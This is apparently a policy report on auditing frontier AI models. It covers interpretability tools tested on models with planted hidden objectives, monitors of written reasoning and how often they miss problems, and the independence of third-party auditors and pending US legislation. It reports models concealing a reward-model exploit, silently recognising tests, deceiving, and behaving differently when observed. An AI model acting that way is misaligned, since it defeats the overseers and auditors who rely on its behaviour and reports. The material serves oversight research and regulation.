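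In AuditBench, the investigator had to name a behaviour, which often showed in the model's answers. In the other benchmark, Anthropic's auditor had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting documented errors in reward models. The auditor could learn through conversation that the model put chocolate in a recipe, but the model had learned to hide the reason. In a typical successful run, the auditor asked for a recipe, used a tool to read the activations behind the answer and found a description that mentioned known reward-model biases. The tool did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the auditor found. Activations may therefore be more useful for explaining a behaviour than for discovering it.

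AuditBench did not include natural language autoencoders, and Anthropic's test used a different auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's test also involved only one target model, so its percentages are weak evidence of how the autoencoders would do on the 56 models in AuditBench.

The researchers also had an advantage that a blind auditor would lack. They trained the tool on a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had located a pattern for reward-model bias. A version trained on a later layer described individual biases but did not mention reward models. An auditor who had chosen that layer could have missed the objective.

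The scoring deserves some caution too. The researchers changed an earlier scoring guide because it gave too little credit to auditors who used internals to prove their case. The change is reasonable, since such evidence can establish the point, but it favoured the tool they were testing. They checked the new guide against 22 reports they had graded by hand.

Even with these advantages, the auditor failed in at least 85% of runs without access to the training data. When it could search the early training data, which contained the invented study, it often found the documents almost immediately and gained nothing from the tool. Building the tool also takes a lot of computing power. For one open model with 27 billion weights, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 specialised chips.

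### Internal evidence in a written report

A regulator or customer will usually see an auditor's report instead of the model's activations. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) tested how internal evidence affects such reports. Yoo asked an AI auditor, Qwen 2.5 7B, to report on the obligations, rights and exceptions in 60 passages from AI laws and policies. The auditor wrote ten reports on each passage, 600 in total. It always had the passage, but each of the ten reports used a different arrangement of additional evidence. Some of this evidence came from the activations of another model, Gemma 2 2B, as it read the passage.

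Human reviewers scored 240 of the reports on a scale of 1 to 5. Grounding measures how well a report ties its claims to the passage. A lower score is better for misuse of evidence.

| Additional evidence | Correctness | Grounding | Usefulness | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and quotations from the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
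| Internal evidence from a different passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

With internal evidence alone, the reports were almost as correct as before, but much less grounded in the passage. The auditor cited labels such as "transparency" that matched the general subject but did not support a claim about who had to do what. Adding the notes and quotations restored the grounding and made the reports slightly more useful than those with notes alone. Yoo cautions that this combined package had about 23 pieces of evidence instead of three, so the quotations may not explain the whole improvement.

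In the last arrangement, the auditor unknowingly received internal evidence about a different passage. Even so, 39 of the 60 reports scored at least 4 for both correctness and misuse. The auditor could get the policy right by reading the passage, then cite irrelevant activations as support. Only three of those 39 warned that the evidence was weak. A reader who checked only whether the conclusion was sensible would have missed the problem.

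The study does not test whether internals help auditors find hidden behaviour, because the passage already contained everything the auditor needed. Reports written from notes alone also have an advantage on the misuse scores, since they had no internal evidence to misuse. Both models were very small, and a human expert or a stronger AI auditor might have noticed the mismatch. But swapping in another model's activations is a useful check for any audit, because if the auditor writes an equally confident report, the activations are not supporting it.

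### Do planted problems resemble real ones?

All the auditing games depend on planted behaviours, and the way researchers plant a behaviour can affect how easily a tool finds it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small open models three harmless habits, including bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that each habit appeared about equally often with each method, but the tools' success still varied widely.

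Models were often harder to read when the researchers mixed the habit into a normal stage of the developer's training instead of adding it afterwards. Models that learned the habit only from another model's answers also tended to be harder to read. Activation oracles, which are AI models trained to answer questions about activations, had an average success rate of 16.3% on such models, compared with 41.1% on models trained directly. The tools generally worked best when the researchers could compare a model with its earlier version, which an auditor of a frontier model may not have.

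Planting a behaviour in a model through training can also make some auditing tools look worse than they are. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that this training can damage a model's general abilities. One model that had learned to answer only "yes" or "no" could no longer explain its decisions, which made it harder to audit. In 19 of the models from the submarine study and its companions, a tool that translates activations into words tended to reveal the planted behaviour more clearly when the model had kept more of its original knowledge.

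Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected odd behaviour that models already showed instead of planting it. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers changed two misleading names in the code, it made the error in 1 of 30. They then asked another AI model to predict whether changes like this would alter a behaviour. Access to internals through activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or natural language autoencoders did not improve its predictions over reading the conversation alone.

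The researchers' explanation is that a planted behaviour often appears in the activations as something foreign to the conversation, such as a secret word nobody has mentioned, whereas an ordinary error usually comes from something in the prompt. The tools often described both the error and its cause but almost never connected them. This negative result is more credible because three of the researchers helped develop natural language autoencoders.

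Karvonen and colleagues also reconsidered the published examples in which that tool had explained a model's behaviour, including the case of the model that answered English questions in other languages. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. These examples therefore do not show that investigators needed the tool, though it may have saved them time.

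Predicting how a changed prompt will affect a model's behaviour is only a substitute for finding a hidden motive. Anyone who can query the model can test such a prediction by changing the prompt. Checking whether a model behaved well because it silently recognised a test is harder. Access to internals could be most valuable in such cases, but the researchers consider the tools' failure on easier ones a bad sign.

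The experiments give auditors good reason to ask for internals as a source of leads. Even a tool that is often wrong can be useful, because an auditor can follow up its leads by questioning the model, searching the training data or retraining a copy. The experiments give much less reason to clear a model because a tool found nothing. When a company reports such a result, it should also report how many planted problems the same tool found and how they were planted.

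## How evidence from internals could serve laws and regulators

A regulator who learns of a suspicious pattern in a model's activations could ask for more tests, block a release or do nothing, and current rules give little guidance on which to choose. In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues observed that governance efforts rarely specify how anyone would use an understanding of a model's internals. Their review proposes using it to assess risks, forecast abilities, monitor models, investigate incidents and trace copyrighted training data.

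### Five uses and the duties behind them

The table pairs each use with an existing legal duty and with the claim that somebody would have to support.

| Use | Legal duty | Claim that needs support |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | EU AI Act: assess and reduce systemic risks | The model will behave as well in use as in tests |
| Forecasting | The same duty, which also covers risks from a model's development | A model in training will soon gain a dangerous ability |
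| Monitoring | EU AI Act: monitor high-risk systems after they go on the market | The system is not concealing a failure |
| Incident investigation | EU AI Act: report serious incidents and corrective measures; California's SB 53: report some cases of deception by a model | What caused the model's action, and what the model had recognised |
| Copied training data | US copyright law; EU AI Act: respect copyright and summarise training data | The model learned from a particular work |

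In risk assessment, internal evidence can already show that a test result deserves less trust. For example, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 was aware of being tested without saying so, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that Anthropic confirmed this with independent methods. A regulator who receives a clean test report could ask how often the model showed such awareness and request more realistic tests. The tools cannot yet support the larger claim in the table, because they often miss problems that researchers have planted.

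Forecasting is the least developed use. An ability such as hacking might depend on several simpler skills, and researchers who recognised those skills inside a half-trained model could warn a regulator early. But the tools that auditors have tried are designed to find problems a model already has. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) add in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that much interpretability research uses small models and simplified tasks, so its findings may not carry over to realistic ones. For now, repeated tests during training are a better basis for a warning.

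Companies use model internals for monitoring, but Anthropic's monitors of this kind are not reliable enough to be a primary defence. A regulator could accept them as one safeguard among several. Some improvements to monitoring don't require interpretability. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), a blog post about the Hugging Face attack, quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its existing monitor for written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but the monitor was not running at the time. An inspector can check whether a company has switched on a monitor much more easily than whether the monitor interprets a model correctly.

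The same attack shows how investigators can lose access to internal evidence. Henry reports that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" do not appear in METR's 91-page report or OpenAI's 51-page one. A word search is crude evidence, but METR stated that it could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. Investigators rarely need stored activations, because they can recompute them by running the saved text through the same weights. A rule requiring companies to keep the text and the weights after a serious incident would therefore preserve most of the internal evidence.

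Evidence from a model's internals could matter a great deal where a legal duty depends on deception, as one of SB 53's does. Written reasoning alone could not settle, for instance, whether Claude Mythos 5 really believed it was in a simulation. Even with good tools, an investigator would have to decide what counts as deception by a model. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) argues that researchers should examine the field's concepts and assumptions as well as the models.

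In a copyright case, an author might want to show that a model learned from a particular book. If the court can obtain the developer's records of its training data, they would usually be better evidence than influence functions, which estimate how much a training example affected a model's behaviour. Orgad and colleagues cite studies that used influence functions to find mislabelled examples and to train robots on a third of the original data. Those uses only require the estimates to be right on average, but a court needs the estimate for one book to be right.

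### Explaining one decision

Some laws require that individual decisions be explained to the people they affect. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind certain automated decisions. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on many high-risk systems. Amodei (2025), in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, cites mortgage assessment as a field where such requirements keep companies from using opaque models.

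A rejected mortgage applicant wants to know which facts counted against the application. The lender can check an explanation by changing the applicant's income and running the model again. A regulator concerned about a frontier model's dispositions, meaning how it tends to behave across many situations, needs evidence of how the model would behave on inputs that nobody has tried. Neither kind of evidence can replace the other. For example, an accurate explanation of one mortgage rejection would not help the regulator predict whether a frontier model would sabotage its own monitoring.

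Explanations written for individuals can also be false. *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) cites research showing that a company could manipulate SHAP, a popular explanation tool, so that it attributes a decision to harmless factors when the model relied on a sensitive one. A regulator should therefore not treat compliance with an explanation duty as evidence that a model is safe.

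### The dispute over interpretability as safety evidence

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues that interpretability is urgent because developers train a model's behaviour rather than program it, and training could produce an unintended tendency to deceive or seek power. Behavioural tests are a poor way to find such a tendency, since a deceptive model would try to pass them. A reliable "brain scan" might find it directly. In April 2025, Amodei expected such a tool within 5 to 10 years, but thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

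Amodei wanted governments to speed up interpretability research without making scans compulsory, because it was not yet clear what a law should require. Companies would instead have to disclose their safety practices, including how they used interpretability before a release. Amodei also favoured limits on chip exports to China, which might give democracies a lead of a year or two that they could use to make interpretability work. But the lead provides extra time only if the leading companies slow down, and export limits do not make them do so.

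Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind used to hold a similar view, but in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda argues that its supporters apply a double standard. They are right that a model can fake good behaviour, but interpretability also has serious flaws, because concepts overlap in the activations and the tools introduce their own errors. Nanda doubts that either interpretability or behavioural testing can provide highly reliable safeguards against AI far more capable than people, though Nanda admits that this is a forecast and that AI researchers might find something better.

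Nanda still wants interpretability as one layer of protection, because its mistakes may differ from those of other methods. Suppose a behavioural test and a probe each miss 20% of dangerous cases. If their mistakes are independent, both methods miss only 4% of these cases, but if they miss the same cases, using both still misses 20%.

One reader of Nanda's essay objected that it relied too much on written reasoning, because future models might reason in ways people cannot observe. The decline in readable reasoning in GPT-6 Astra supports this objection. Another reader suspected that experiments exaggerate how well questioning a model works, since companies train commercial models much harder to sound friendly than researchers train their test models. If so, internals should be more useful on real products. Karvonen and colleagues' 2026 experiments give little sign of this, because tools that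 examine internals did not improve predictions about odd behaviour that nobody had planted.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an AI Frontiers essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) reject the attempt to explain a model through its individual parts. They compare it to forecasting the weather by tracing every molecule in the air. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, so any explanation short enough for a person to grasp would leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

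They also list disappointing results. One method highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model, but the highlighted parts barely changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values. In a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, researchers spent months finding components involved in one task. Those components performed worse when the researchers slightly changed the task's format.

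This is a good argument against expecting a complete explanation of a model. It is weaker against a probe, which checks for one property without explaining the rest. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped develop and which finds patterns across many activations and strengthens or suppresses them. Representation engineering also requires access to the model's internals, so a regulator who agreed with their criticism would still have a reason to seek that access.

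Work in 2026 partly supports each side. Hendrycks and Hiscott called the returns on interpretability "roughly nonexistent", which looks too harsh now that auditors have used it to detect when models recognize a test without saying so. But the teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved away from seeking a complete explanation. Anthropic also aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, and Lindsey's account of the current monitors suggests that it will miss this date.

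In a June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that measures such as transparency laws and export controls "are not enough". Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) covered his call for stronger laws, including testing before release and government power to stop dangerous models. An official who blocks a model has to defend the decision, perhaps in court. One reader of Nanda's essay doubted that anything except a model's behaviour would convince other people that it was deceptive. If that reader is right, internal evidence would be most useful for helping investigators choose which behaviour to test.

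Orgad and colleagues call interpretability research actionable if it leads somebody to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. A regulator could use this standard to judge the evidence in a company's report, by asking whether the findings led anyone to delay a release, retrain the model or run another test.

### Proving that a dangerous mechanism is absent

An auditor who finds a mechanism for deception in a model can show it to others, but showing that a model contains none is much harder. Nanda asks whether researchers would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model before they could rule one out.

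One proposed answer is to run only the part of the model that researchers understand. If they understood 99.9% of it, they could leave out the remaining 0.1%, along with anything dangerous hidden there. One objection in the same discussion is that existing explanations cover only about 20% to 50% of the tiny parts they address. Another is that a supposedly understood part could still carry hidden information, for instance in the exact strengths of its features.

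Some arithmetic shows how little a clean result may prove. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden mechanism, and uses a tool that would find it with probability *d* and never raises a false alarm. If the tool finds nothing, the remaining chance is

0.1(1 − *d*) / [0.1(1 − *d*) + 0.9].

In Anthropic's test, auditors who used natural language autoencoders without access to the training data found the hidden objective in at most 15% of runs. If *d*, the chance that an audit detects a hidden objective when there is one, is 15%, a clean result lowers the probability that a model has a hidden objective from 10% to only 8.6%. That probability falls to 4.3% if *d* is 60% and to about 0.1% if *d* is 99%. Auditors can estimate *d* only from problems they already know about, and it may be much lower for a mechanism that arose by accident.

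A regulator could ask a developer for a narrow claim, for example that a probe with a known detection rate found no lies about deleted files in 10,000 sessions. Alternatively, the developer could show that the model lacks the permissions it would need to cause serious harm, even if it tried. Researchers in AI control, which aims to keep even a hostile model from doing damage, mostly take this second approach. It avoids having to prove what the model's goals are, but it becomes harder as companies give agents more access.

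### Requiring developers to report internal evidence

Lawmakers could extend Amodei's disclosure proposal by requiring developers to report what they found in a model's internals before releasing it. A useful report would name the model version and the tools used, state how well those tools have found deliberately planted problems, and describe any decision that the findings changed. Officials could treat a worrying finding as a reason to investigate, but not as proof that the model is dangerous.

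Like the deadlines for reporting incidents, such a rule could discourage companies from looking for problems. Lawmakers could reduce this effect by requiring a minimum set of checks and by making clear that reporting a problem is not itself a violation.

Companies might also fill their reports with what Sengupta and colleagues call "explanation theater", convincing accounts that fail under scrutiny. The researchers, who work at a company called Lexsi Labs, still favour using internal evidence in audits, certification and insurance. In Yoo's experiment, an auditor reached a correct conclusion but cited activations from the wrong passage, which shows how easily a flawed account can accompany a correct conclusion. A reporting rule would be of little use unless someone could test whether the evidence supported the claims.

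### Standard tools and reference results for auditors

A public body could maintain a set of tools for auditors and publish what each tool shows on models with known problems and on harmless ones. These results would help auditors interpret a suspicious pattern. In the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game, for example, an auditor who had seen the pattern about refusing unethical requests in several harmless models would have been less likely to mistake it for sandbagging.

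The set would be difficult to keep current. Researchers usually have to build sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders for a specific model, and Sengupta and colleagues note that autoencoder features can differ from one training run to the next, so an auditor could not look up last year's "concealment" feature in this year's model. Developers might also train their models to look harmless to the published tools, so the public body would have to keep some reference models secret.

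Simple tools would be easier to maintain. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda called probes a "really boring technique" that works. Orgad and colleagues report that prompting and further training often change a model's behaviour more effectively than interpretability methods do. They also report that people outside the field rarely have the expertise to use those methods. A standard set should therefore include ordinary questioning and retraining, so that auditors can see whether internal access added anything.

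### Protecting monitorability

Monitorability is how well people can tell, from the available evidence, what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Developers can reduce it without meaning to. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from several AI companies and other organisations, recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. A law could go further and require developers to disclose whether they rewarded or penalised what a model wrote in its reasoning, or changed its design so that it could do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

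OpenAI volunteered some of this information about Astra, but outsiders cannot compare its statement with another company's because there is no shared definition of "significant" pressure on a model's reasoning. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends developing standards for measuring monitorability.

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* proposes three kinds of test. In an intervention test, researchers change something in the prompt, such as adding a patient's opinion, and see whether a monitor can tell from the written reasoning that the change influenced the answer. A process test checks whether the reasoning reveals how the model reached its answer. An outcome-property test checks whether the monitor can recognise a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated. All three require researchers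 to know what really happened, which can be hard to establish in realistic tasks.

Regulators could use tests of how well an agent can be monitored to decide how closely a company must watch it. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) suggests that measurements of monitoring performance could show how much and what kind of monitoring a powerful agent needs. An agent whose reasoning is hard to read might have to work with fewer permissions or more human review.

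Making a model easier to monitor can cost money. According to *Monitoring Monitorability*, a smaller model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly and be easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power overall. That extra cost is easier to justify for an agent that controls part of a power grid than for a chatbot that suggests recipes.

A ban on training that affects written reasoning could also rule out useful safety methods. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of process supervision, in which developers train a model on its reasoning steps as well as its answer. This could make the model safer even if its reasoning becomes a less dependable guide to what it is doing. A disclosure rule would let developers use such methods while allowing outsiders to examine that choice.

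Written reasoning may become less useful whatever the law requires. *Loss of oversight*, a May 2026 report by the UK AI Security Institute, found that experts disagreed about whether models that reason mostly in their activations would replace those that reason in writing. Many thought developers could eventually train models specifically to be easier to oversee, but they disagreed about whether the effects would last outside training. The institute's *Technical primer*, published in December 2026, still describes the limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood. A law that protects only written reasoning could therefore quickly become outdated. Requiring developers to report how well their whole monitoring system works would be safer.

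### Reviewing the interpretability claims themselves

Specialists can disagree about what they have found inside a model. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study later found that both were partly right but could not be compared directly because their methods differed.

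A common technique called activation patching shows how such disagreements arise. Suppose a model correctly answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Researchers replace Dallas with Miami, which changes the answer. They then run the Miami question again, but copy in the activations that one part of the model, *k*, produced for the Dallas question. The effect of that part is

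Δ(*k*) = *F*(Miami run with *k* replaced) − *F*(Miami run),

where *F* measures how strongly the model favours "Austin". A large effect suggests that *k* carries information about Texas. But the result can depend on which city the researchers substitute, and on whether *F* uses the model's probabilities or the raw scores behind them. A regulator who read only that a company had "located" a mechanism would not know about these choices.

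Lan and colleagues propose that reviewers ask researchers to try an explanation on new kinds of input, include randomly chosen examples and report failures. Researchers would also run the same method on a model with random weights, where a real finding ought to disappear, and change the supposed mechanism to see whether the behaviour changes. The image-highlighting method that Hendrycks and Hiscott criticise failed a check of this kind.

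The proposal also includes a public platform where researchers would post criticisms, failed replications and corrections after a paper comes out. The platform would record which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on, so that if an assumption or experiment failed, reviewers could see which claims were in doubt. Lan and colleagues cite GRADE, a system that doctors and researchers use to rate the certainty of medical evidence, as a precedent for shared guidelines.

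They warn that passing a checklist would not prove a study correct, and that nobody should rely on their system before researchers have tested it. The system also suits open models better than closed ones. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat an experiment on an open model, but only Anthropic, or an auditor it gives access to, can repeat one on Claude's activations. If a company wants officials to rely on internal evidence about a closed model, it will have to let somebody else rerun the experiments.

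## Who audits the companies, and who pays

Someone has to choose and pay the outsider who reruns a company's experiments. AI companies have mostly decided for themselves whom to let in. Brundage and colleagues find that companies can also strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the public learns from it. Even an honest auditor has reasons to be gentle with a company that has this much influence over the audit.

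### Five ways to lose independence

An auditor is independent if its conclusions do not depend on what the audited company wants. Even when the auditor is a separate organization, its independence is affected by who pays it, who appoints it, where its staff have worked or hope to work, who sets the scope of the audit, and who controls publication.

A company that pays its auditor can reward a favorable report. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would let AI developers pay their auditors but forbid fees that depend on the result. It would also forbid a developer to hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. These rules would stop developers from tying payment to a favorable report, but an auditor who hopes for next year's contract may still soften its findings.

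Letting a company choose its auditor can bias the audit even when someone else pays for it. The company can interview several auditors and pick the one with the easiest tests, and auditors who know this have a reason to make their tests easier. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to prevent this.

Auditors and AI companies also recruit from the same small group of experts. An auditor who wants a job at the company may hesitate to criticise it, and one who recently left the company may end up checking their own work. Early versions of AB 1405, a Californian law on AI auditors, required a 12-month gap between working for a company and auditing it, in either order. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the final law forbids auditors to seek or accept a job with the company only while they are taking part in the audit. They could therefore apply for one as soon as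 their part ends. The law also excludes auditors with an employment interest that could reasonably impair their independence, which may cover some recent employees.

An audit's narrow scope is easy to overlook because the report can still be accurate. METR was free to reach its own conclusions about the Hugging Face attack, but only on seven agreed questions. Likewise, an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own safety framework may find perfect compliance with a weak one.

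A company that controls publication can undo the other protections. Under Amodei's September 2026 plan for embedded evaluators, Anthropic could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable, but it could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". A referee could settle some of these disputes, and the FRONTIER Act would give a federal official that role for reports on the largest developers. The official could read the original text and decide whether a redaction was justified.

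### What happened in Gujarat when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on these conflicts comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. State rules already required such plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

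About half of the plants kept this system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a common pool, at a flat rate high enough to cover proper measurements. Technical staff then repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the old arrangement, more than the auditors' character or skill, produced the false reports.

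Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The worst polluters accounted for most of the reduction.

AI companies that choose and pay their own auditors create the same conflict of interest, which is good reason to expect some of the same bias. The remedy is harder to copy because not every AI audit finding can be checked by repeating a measurement. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit. Some AI audits can be rechecked almost as easily, for example by repeating a test on the same version of a model. But when an audit judges whether managers take safety seriously, there is nothing to remeasure, and two competent auditors might honestly disagree.

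Random assignment also works best when there are many auditors and many companies. With half a dozen frontier developers and a handful of qualified auditors, each company would soon know all the candidates. A newly assigned team would have to learn the company's systems, and a company might object to a team that had just seen a rival's secrets. Keeping an assigned auditor for several years would make both problems less frequent, but it would also give the auditor more time to grow close to the company.

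A common pool looks easier to introduce. Illinois already lets a state agency divide the cost of administering its AI safety law among the large developers, and legislators could use a similar levy to pay for audits. The cost would not be a serious obstacle. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit with moderate assurance costs $1 million or more. The FRONTIER Act's audit requirement would apply to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, so a $1 million audit would cost the smallest of them about 0.3% of their average annual AI spending.

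However, paying auditors from a pool might not work well on its own. The trial combined random assignment, fixed pay and rechecks, so it can't show how much each contributed. If a company still chose its auditor, the auditor would have a reason to please the company even when paid from a pool.

### Four ways to provide auditors

Company-paid auditors are the quickest to arrange, because the government does not have to build a testing agency or assign auditors. Supporters compare them to accounting firms. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised on the Illinois and California bills, notes that accounting firms stake their reputation on a client's figures. It cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. But the example shows the weakness of relying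 on reputation, since the risk of ruin did not stop Andersen from approving the accounts.

Audits can also create legal trouble for the company that pays for them. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, warns that a report may become a "roadmap" for regulators and evidence in a lawsuit. It recommends that companies review the role of legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers confidential. A company therefore has a financial reason to prefer cautious wording from the auditors it pays.

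Licensing gives the government some control over who audits AI developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Applicants would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry and submit their test methods for approval. An IVO would report at least every six months to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit the report first.

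An IVO would also judge whether the company's precautions were good enough. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to fall short, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This would give IVOs a strong reason to look carefully, but they might also protect themselves by recommending extra precautions in every report.

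The developer would still choose among the licensed IVOs. The bill bans result-based fees in its rules for ordinary compliance audits, but the Under Secretary would write the conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs. The bill would also protect a licensed IVO from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. That protection might persuade more organisations to apply, but the main penalty for careless work would then be losing the licence.

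Government testers have no client to lose, and the law can give them powers that no private auditor has. The EU's AI Office can already demand access to a model. In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the bill would create a compulsory testing programme in the Department of Energy for developers above a set level of computing power.

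Where testing is voluntary, the company can still decide which model to offer and how long the testers get. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Governments also have conflicts of interest. *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reports that Californian state agencies have gained access to Anthropic's Claude tools, so a state tester might have to criticise a supplier that its colleagues rely on. A change of government could also affect how thoroughly the state tests models.

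Evaluators placed inside a company can notice problems outside any agreed scope, but they may come to like the people they are evaluating. Edwards called this arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an auditor gets a badge and a desk, joins the staff for drinks on Fridays and finds it harder to criticise people who are almost friends.

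Working like an employee may affect an evaluator's test results. Krywko describes an August 2026 study in which Transluce gave models the same tasks but changed who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the person seemed to work for an AI laboratory. An embedded evaluator using an ordinary staff account might therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public does, and should repeat some tests under other identities.

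Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to admit the evaluators and negotiated their terms. The ASSURE Act, a bill introduced in California in December 2026, would have the state assign evaluators instead. That would remove the company's choice of evaluator, but not the daily contact that worries Chiodo and Edwards. Rotating the evaluators would help with that, but it would also replace people just as they had learned how the company works.

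### Accreditation and the "auditor of auditors"

If auditors have reasons to be lenient, somebody needs to check them too. Brundage and colleagues propose a tiered accreditation programme with separate endorsements for specialities. They also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed on US stock markets. The new body would write standards, subject to final government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for bad work. In the meantime, they want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of how good the audits are.

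Some contributors to these proposals work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out such assessments and could gain work from an audit requirement. This does not make the proposals wrong, but it is a good reason to give the government final approval of the standards. If established auditors controlled the accreditation body, they could set entry requirements to keep out new competitors.

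Accreditation shows that an auditor was competent when it applied, but the Gujarat trial suggests that surprise rechecks of finished work are also important. The FRONTIER Act would similarly let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. The recheck would be more convincing if the developer could not choose who carried it out.

There may not be enough qualified people to do these audits. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs the same range of expertise as the team that built the system, because otherwise some roles would have nobody able to audit them. Most people who know how to train a frontier model learned at the companies that need auditing, so strict rules against industry ties would exclude many of the best-qualified candidates. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting auditors subcontract or form consortia when no single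 organisation has all the skills. A university group could then test a model while accountants examined the company's internal controls. The FRONTIER Act would also allow subcontracting, but would hold the lead organisation responsible for the whole audit.

The shortage could also delay oversight. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have up to a year to hire an IVO after the first one with room for a client received its licence. If nobody qualified, the duty would never begin. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on how many IVOs there were, whether they could meet demand and how independent they were. A fixed starting date would avoid the delay, but it could push developers towards auditors who weren't ready.

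### The rules in December 2026

Of the US measures in the table, only the Illinois law requires AI developers to have an audit.

| Measure | Status | What it provides | What it leaves to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits from 1 January 2028 | Yearly audit of compliance with the law | Auditor, fee and risk thresholds |
| California SB 813 | Law; state agency to act by 1 January 2028 | A process for designating IVOs | Whether to use one |
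| California AB 1405 | Law; registry by 1 January 2029 | Registration and conduct rules for auditors | Whether to have an audit |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted in 2026 | A study of licensing | Whether to have an audit |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill, introduced 23 July 2026 | Yearly audits, plus IVOs for the largest developers | Which auditor and which licensed IVO |
| ASSURE Act (AB 1) | California bill, introduced 7 December 2026 | State-assigned evaluators inside large developers | No choice of evaluator |
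| White House accord | Voluntary, signed 29 September 2026 | An external auditor, hired by 31 December 2026 | Auditor, finishing date and whether to comply at all |

According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the state's audit duty covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company that first meets these criteria later gets 90 days before the duty applies. The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety. Its report must state whether the company has substantially complied with the law, explain any deviations and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must send it to the state and publish a summary and a redacted copy.

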